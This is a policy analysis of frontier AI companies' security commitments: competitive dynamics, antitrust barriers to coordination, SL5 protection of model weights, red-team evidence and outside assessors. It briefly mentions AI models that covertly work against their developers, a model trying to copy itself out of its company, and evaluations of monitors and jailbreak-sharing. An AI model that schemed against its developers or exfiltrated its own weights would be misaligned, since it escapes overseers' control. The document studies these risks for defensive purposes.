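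Several real safety policies let a company relax its protections because of what a competitor does, though the policies contain more than promises to match competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time, which could happen without any company breaking a promise. Suppose four companies' safeguards stop 90 percent of harmful requests, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50 percent. If the four need only stay stricter than the newcomer, they could all drop to 55 percent, and they wouldn't have to improve if the newcomer later reached 54 percent.

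OpenAI limits this by requiring that such a change not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but four companies could each reduce their security slightly and judge their own contribution to the risk negligible. If each reduction added 1 percent to the total risk, the four together would add about 4 percent.

### The case for relative commitments

Relative commitments can also push standards up. Varian shows this in the weakest-link case by having the parties move in turn, each seeing what the previous one did. Suppose company A would go as high as level 4 and company B as high as level 3, as long as the other did the same. If A moves first, it chooses level 3 because it knows B will match it. They end up at the highest level both will accept, rather than at level 1 or 2.

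This is a good reason for a company to commit early and publicly. But committing early works only if B can see what A has done, and B's willingness still sets the limit. The level companies would accept may also be too low for the public, because the companies don't bear most of the harm.

Public comparisons may help by showing that a protection is feasible, since companies can't easily call it impractical once a competitor has adopted it. Companies could improve a lot by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 policies on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

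There is little recent evidence that companies are catching up with the best. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Of the eight it had also graded the previous winter, one improved, three kept the same grade and four fell. Small changes may not mean much, since the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

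Five companies did publish or update fuller safety policies, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so the law may explain this improvement better than competition does.

The other main argument for relative commitments is that a careful company that stops building dangerous models on its own leaves that work to less careful ones. The arithmetic partly supports this. If four companies each have a 2 percent chance of a theft and a fifth has a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 35 percent. If one of the careful companies stops and has nothing worth stealing, the chance falls only to 34 percent. If that company instead stays and persuades the careless one to cut its risk to 10 percent, the chance falls to 17 percent.

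In this example, the whole benefit of staying comes from improving the careless company. A company that uses this argument should therefore be able to show what it has done to make its competitors more secure. It also has to consider the harm it does by staying, since its progress pressures the others to keep up, and they may cut corners to do so.

Another weakness is that every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if all five do, none stops. The Future of Life Institute observed something like this in calls for a pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind. Each call was conditional on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and no company committed to going first. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models on its own, which shows one company can at least take a limited step without waiting for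 the others.

### What companies can find out about each other

A company can match its competitors only if it knows what they do. It can test their safeguards against misuse, but their protection against theft is mostly hidden.

For the Future of Life Institute's index, a panel of seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, including test results and published policies. The institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it can't independently verify their claims. A good grade is therefore not evidence that a company's weights are secure.

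The institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards. Anthropic came first, but with only a C+. A ranking alone would have shown that Anthropic was ahead of the others, but not that the reviewers considered even the best company far from adequate.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine completed. The four that didn't reply, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, had the lowest overall scores. Not replying may partly explain their low scores, because the index rewards disclosure. But if the public depends on the weakest company's security, it is worrying that outsiders know least about the companies that seem weakest.

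Companies do tell each other some things in private. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, signed an agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers three subjects:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards
- threats, such as who is trying to break in and how
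- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop data for testing how models respond to requests that could have harmless or dangerous uses. The update doesn't give examples of attacks that the sharing prevented, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it has made.

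The agreement should help with the parts of security that resemble total effort or best shot. One company's fix or warning about an attacker can protect all the others. But the listed subjects don't include how well each member protects its weights, which a company would need to know to match its competitors.

The agreement also doesn't yet cover every company. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the careless company in the earlier example is outside the group, sharing information among the four careful ones does little for the public. Halving each one's chance of theft from 2 to 1 percent lowers the overall risk from 35 to 33 percent. Reducing the outsider's chance from 30 to 20 percent would lower it to 26 percent. The Forum's plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other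 leading AI companies, could therefore be more valuable than sharing more among its members.

### Antitrust objections to coordination

Companies could escape the circularity by agreeing on a high common standard, but US antitrust law limits agreements between competitors because companies often use them to raise prices or keep others out. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of an antitrust investigation may deter even beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing.

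The problem's seriousness depends on what the companies agree to do. The most controversial proposal is to slow development together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to cooperate on this and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that they had made an illegal agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

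*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to replacing each company's own responsibility with "collective restraint," not to a company slowing down by itself. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, though that pressure is also the companies' best reason for wanting an agreement.

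Senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the idea has opponents in and outside government. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse." The Trump administration called it "moat-digging," which suggests an attempt to keep smaller competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

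That suspicion could also apply to a common security standard. If meeting the standard costs $50 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 1 percent of it, while a company with $50 million in revenue spends all of it. A standard could avoid much of this problem by applying only to companies whose models are dangerous enough to need the protection, though a small company with such a model would still have to pay.

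Antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. A third questioned whether the agencies may weigh safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

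Companies could get more certainty without an exemption by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's agreement supports his argument, since Forum members have exchanged information about attacks for more than a year under rules designed to comply with antitrust law.

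The agencies may soon clarify how much further companies can go. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to define safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare suggests that Congress could model protections on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Such protections would probably help companies exchange warnings and test defenses together, but they wouldn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow down.

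A government could instead set the minimum itself. Varian finds that a legal standard of care can solve the weakest-link problem if anyone who falls below it has to pay for the others' losses. Everyone then has the same high level to aim for and no longer has to guess what the others will do. It works less well to make a party pay whenever the defense fails, however careful that party was. Those who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves.

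A government standard also wouldn't require an agreement between competitors. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they don't object to AI companies asking for regulation. But President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for it, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

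## Setting and checking a standard against a determined attacker

A security standard is useful only if other people can tell when a company falls short of it. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone can clearly verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, but a promise to be "highly secure" has the same problem.

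### Writing a standard that a company could fail

A testable standard has five parts: the attacker, how much effort they make, the asset they want, how long the company must hold out, and the chance of failure it accepts. The table gives an example for theft and one for misuse.

| Part | Theft of weights | Misuse of a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A leading state, in one of its top-priority operations | A criminal group |
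| Effort | 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Up to $1 million and 1,000 attempts |
| Asset | Every copy of the most capable model's weights | Working instructions for a biological weapon |
| Period | Two years | Three months |
| Accepted chance of failure | 10 to 20 percent | 1 percent |

The misuse example is invented. The theft example follows a definition that one participant gave in an online debate about AI security. He said that weights are safe from states if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal them would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years, and he thought this was roughly what RAND's SL5 means.

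A critic in the same debate, who used to work in security, first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three main goals, alongside its own survival. The intended meaning was one of the three cyberattacks that China cares about most that year. These readings imply very different amounts of effort, so a standard should state the attacker's effort in people, money and time, as RAND does.

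The accepted chance of failure also needs care, since the highest value in the theft example is twice the lowest. If the risk is spread evenly, an 80 percent chance of avoiding theft for two years means about an 11 percent chance of theft each year, and a 90 percent chance means about 5 percent. If five companies each met the 80 percent version, and thefts were independent, the chance that at least one had its weights stolen within two years would be 67 percent. Reducing that to 10 percent would require each company to have a 98 percent chance of avoiding theft.

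Real policies usually leave this number out. The Anthropic policy in force in 2025 listed the attackers it covered and said the company should be "highly protected" against most attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policy 10 percent on the criterion for numerical containment thresholds because the policy set no figure for its security measures to meet. Without one, two people could agree on the list of attackers and still disagree about whether a 70 percent chance of holding out was good enough.

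### The dispute over keeping states out

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state.

The critic in the online debate doubted that even RAND's recommended measures would work. The critic thought that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in daily use against such an operation for two years, and that no company would accept the required isolation or the controls on suppliers. In the critic's experience, organizations that hear what a high level of security requires tend to refuse, adopt something much weaker, and pretend it is equivalent.

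This pessimism has many precedents. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, mentions the theft of millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office, and Israel and the United States' sabotage of Iran's Natanz uranium plant. Iran had taken the plant's security very seriously. The sabotage operation reportedly cost around $1 billion, the same as the budget RAND gives its top class of attacker.

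Brundage nevertheless thinks companies can protect model weights, for two reasons. The weights of a large model take up several terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, including most of the company's own researchers. People can send requests to the model and receive answers while the weights stay where they are. A company can therefore physically limit how much data leaves the building.

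Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and each token of an answer takes up four bytes. A research group that receives 10,000 tokens a second needs a connection that carries 40 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out through that connection would take about 19 months, even if the thief used all of its capacity. A public service that sends out a million tokens a second needs a connection 100 times as fast, which could carry the weights out in about six days. Limiting the connection to the speed needed for answers therefore protects an internal research model much better than a popular product, although the company would presumably notice a theft that used the product's full connection, because customers would stop getting answers.

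Brundage also points out that some valuable things stay safe while people rely on them. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and companies routinely protect the cryptographic keys that secure internet commerce. These comparisons only partly answer the critic. A thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, which makes the theft harder to notice than a missing warhead. A model also has to run constantly on many chips, while the most important keys can stay offline most of the time.

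AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that companies have to try anyway. It reviewed their 2025 policies and found that the companies mostly planned for SL3 to SL4 security, even for powerful AI. It considers this far too weak for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If a thief can take such a model as soon as it exists, its developer can't put much effort into safety without falling behind whoever has the copy. The policies have changed since, but Google still recommends nothing above SL4.

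The main argument against SL5 is that it would make AI companies less productive. Google has cited harm to innovation as a reason not to recommend stronger security for models that help with cyberattacks. Brundage explains that if fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to some projects, and if the company restricts information about its methods, fewer people look at each research problem. Thiergart adds that the strict separation of information typical of US government programs would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive, and that government clearances take too long for an industry with many foreign employees.

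Even a moderate slowdown matters when competitors are close. If security measures slow a company's research by 20 percent, the company does 9.6 months' work in a year and loses 2.4 months, which is most of a three-month lead.

The critic, Brundage and AI Lab Watch therefore largely agree that no company will take all these measures alone. AI Lab Watch concludes that developers have to coordinate. Brundage wants governments and companies to share the cost of research on better security tools. He would concentrate on protecting the weights, and suspects that protecting most research secrets would cost too much.

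Brundage's narrower goal seems more achievable, but it only partly addresses AI Lab Watch's concern. A state that can't get the weights could still use stolen research secrets to catch up if it had enough computing power.

As an easier step, AI Lab Watch also suggests that companies state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and say so when they fall short of it. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes fairly close, since it includes recommendations for the whole industry next to the company's own weaker plans.

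### Progress towards SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 when they need it, but isn't asking them to operate at that level now. Its draft standard, written by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, because companies can't add them at short notice. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, though this doesn't mean that either endorses the draft.

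The draft would put development of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would be kept in even more isolated areas of that network, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, which companies may want to do.

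The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer the chip is in or gets hold of the chip. Current chips don't fully do this, and manufacturers need years to add such features. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. In 2025, Thiergart listed as another open question whether a company could keep running models for customers at SL5.

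| Source | Estimate of time or cost |
|---|---|
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The work needs to happen within one to two years, and is already about three years late |
| AI Lab Watch | Getting there in less than a couple of years is probably prohibitively expensive |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate |
| Nevo | A national effort lasting two to three years, with tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities |

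These are informed guesses, since nobody has built such a facility. Nevo's figure is for large data centers that the government would own and run with private partners. He recommends starting with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These sites would let engineers test the design, and could protect a model if its developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to risk its theft.

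Thiergart says that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together, so companies can work towards SL4 with less outside help. In May 2025 she estimated that most leading companies had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps doing some SL4 work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3, close to the result of the recent security reviews. If both estimates are about right, the companies have gained at most one level in a year and a half, and the remaining levels are harder.

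AI companies may need SL5 before any of them has it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will reach thresholds for automated research before any company reaches SL5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this point could be close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

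### What counts as evidence

The most direct evidence of whether a company meets the standard comes from a red team, a group of experts who attack the company with its permission. The team's resources should be similar to those of the attacker described in the standard. If a team spends $100,000 and fails, that is some evidence that the company can resist criminals with small budgets, but very little evidence that it can resist a state.

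No private red team can spend $1 billion or break the law as a spy would. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical intrusion and deception as well as hacking. In some tests, the testers would start with an employee's login details. This can partly make up for their smaller budget, because a state with years to work would probably get that kind of access anyway.

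Even good tests are much better at exposing poor security than at proving good security. Suppose a company runs eight tests over two years, and the testers have the same independent chance of breaking in each time. If that chance is 50 percent, the company will pass all eight only about 0.4 percent of the time. If it is 10 percent, the company will pass all eight 43 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 10 percent, the company would have to pass 29 tests in a row, which takes more than seven years at one test a quarter, and its network and models will have changed many times by then.

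A company therefore can't establish a figure such as 90 percent from tests alone. It also needs an argument about how an attacker could get in, what would stop them at each stage, and how each defense performed in tests. AI red teams could make testing cheaper, but if the same model attacks the same network 100 times, it may miss the same weakness every time.

Gekker and colleagues report that the experts they consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Irregular, which employs three of the paper's authors, sells both red teaming and auditing. The recommendation to write red-teaming specifications still makes sense, because without a specification a company can hire a weak red team and advertise the result.

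Somebody independent also has to check the tests. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The strictest option it suggests for AI would combine audits, in-person inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblower protection. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five leading AI companies, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. But the government would need to hire people with the right skills.

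### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Theft of model weights can go unnoticed, so a clean record means more if the company is good at detecting theft. Suppose a company is equally likely to be strong, with a 2 percent chance of theft each year, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. If it would notice only a quarter of thefts, five years without a known theft lower the probability that it is weak from 50 to 41 percent. If it would notice nine out of ten, the same five years lower that probability to less than 20 percent.

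A company should report how it tests its ability to detect intrusions, as well as how many it has found. A red team can help by recording how long it went unnoticed, even when it fails to reach the model weights.

The record can also be a poor guide to the future. A state may not have seriously tried to attack today's model, but might assign its best people to attack one that can do AI research by itself. Five years without a known breach would be little evidence that the company could withstand them.

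### Whether outside assessors can examine security

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside assessors. OpenAI's current program does not test protection against theft, and Anthropic's has so far produced reports only on other subjects.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The table draws on that announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

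| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and correct training |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably how well its monitors work |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception (six weeks) |

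This work overlaps a little with security, because Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, and many of the defenses against it also work against spies. But none of the four tasks is to find out whether a foreign state could steal the weights. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

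Anthropic's arrangement is broader. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants independent assessment of its "models and safety practices," which could include security. The Chinese technology news site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that six METR staff have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports.

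METR has used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio. Until one of these evaluators reports on how well Anthropic protects its weights, their presence is not evidence that the weights are safe.

The published results also show the limits of outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

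A report on security would probably need even more redactions, since the details could help a thief. But assessors could publish the standard they used, the red team's budget, starting access and time limit, whether the red team succeeded, and when the company noticed. Readers could then judge the result without learning how to repeat the attack.

Letting in assessors also creates new targets. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody got sensitive information. In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A standard that covers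 only the company's own staff and buildings would miss such cases.

### What to do when the standard is out of reach

If a company's models need SL5 in mid-2027 but the company can't reach it until the end of 2028, it has to manage for eighteen months without the security it needs. It has several options for that period, and most of them work better in combination.

A company can make theft more expensive. If a model is worth $10 billion to a state and an operation has a 10 percent chance of success, the state can justify spending up to $1 billion on it. A company that raises the cost above that may deter an attacker it couldn't reliably stop. Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. Raising the cost of theft is the most practical option because every improvement helps, but the company has to keep improving, since the model's value to a state may rise quickly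 and AI makes attacks cheaper.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights, and letting fewer people reach them, is often a cheaper way to reduce the risk of theft. If each site with a copy has an independent 3 percent chance of a theft in a year, ten sites have a 26 percent chance of at least one, and three sites have a 9 percent chance. Fewer sites may mean slower service and less computing power for training. They also make sabotage easier, since an attacker has to damage fewer places to stop the company from using its model. Thiergart thinks sabotage will become more tempting as AI takes over more AI research, so a company shouldn't keep so few copies that it couldn't recover from losing one.

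Better detection helps if a theft takes time. Suppose an intruder needs six months inside the network before he can take the weights. If the company has a 20 percent chance of noticing him each month, he has a 26 percent chance of staying unnoticed that long. If the company's monthly chance is 40 percent, the intruder's chance falls to about 5 percent. Better detection also makes the company's record more informative. But detection doesn't help once the weights have been copied out of the network, and the best attackers are the hardest to notice. The company also has to be willing to disconnect its systems on a suspicion, which will sometimes interrupt customers when there is no intruder.

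The company can ask the government for help. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies that no company can find out, and they can test defenses with methods that private firms can't legally use. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways the government and the industry could organize security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
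| Standards the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers who sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments. They suggest that the voluntary help a company could get soonest would improve security only in limited areas, and that the approach most likely to stop a state needs a new law. Government involvement could also exclude foreign researchers whom the company depends on, and it would give officials more influence over the technology. The theft of the clearance applications also shows that a government can lose its own secrets.

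Delay is a greater sacrifice, and its effect depends on what the company delays. Postponing a model's release prevents misuse by customers, but the weights already exist and a thief can still take them. To reduce the risk of theft, the company has to postpone the training that would make the model worth stealing. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. They did so after AI models misbehaved, not because they feared theft, but their decisions show that a company can slow down under competitive pressure.

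Delay can make sense even for a company that cares only about its lead. Suppose it is nine months ahead of a foreign competitor, and a theft would eliminate that lead. If it trains the model now with a 50 percent chance of theft, it can expect to keep 4.5 months of its lead. If it waits three months and cuts the chance to 10 percent, it can expect to keep 5.4 months. But if the chance of theft is only 20 percent to begin with, it can expect to keep 7.2 months by training now, so waiting is worse. Delay therefore preserves more of the lead only when the risk is high and the company can reduce it quickly. A company that also counts the harm a stolen model could do to other people should be willing to wait longer.

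The remaining option is to wait to build the model until the company can protect it. The critic in the online debate thought this was the only reliable way to keep the weights from a state that really wanted them. Companies resist this option most because a less careful competitor may build the same model anyway, though that objection is weaker for a company that is well ahead.
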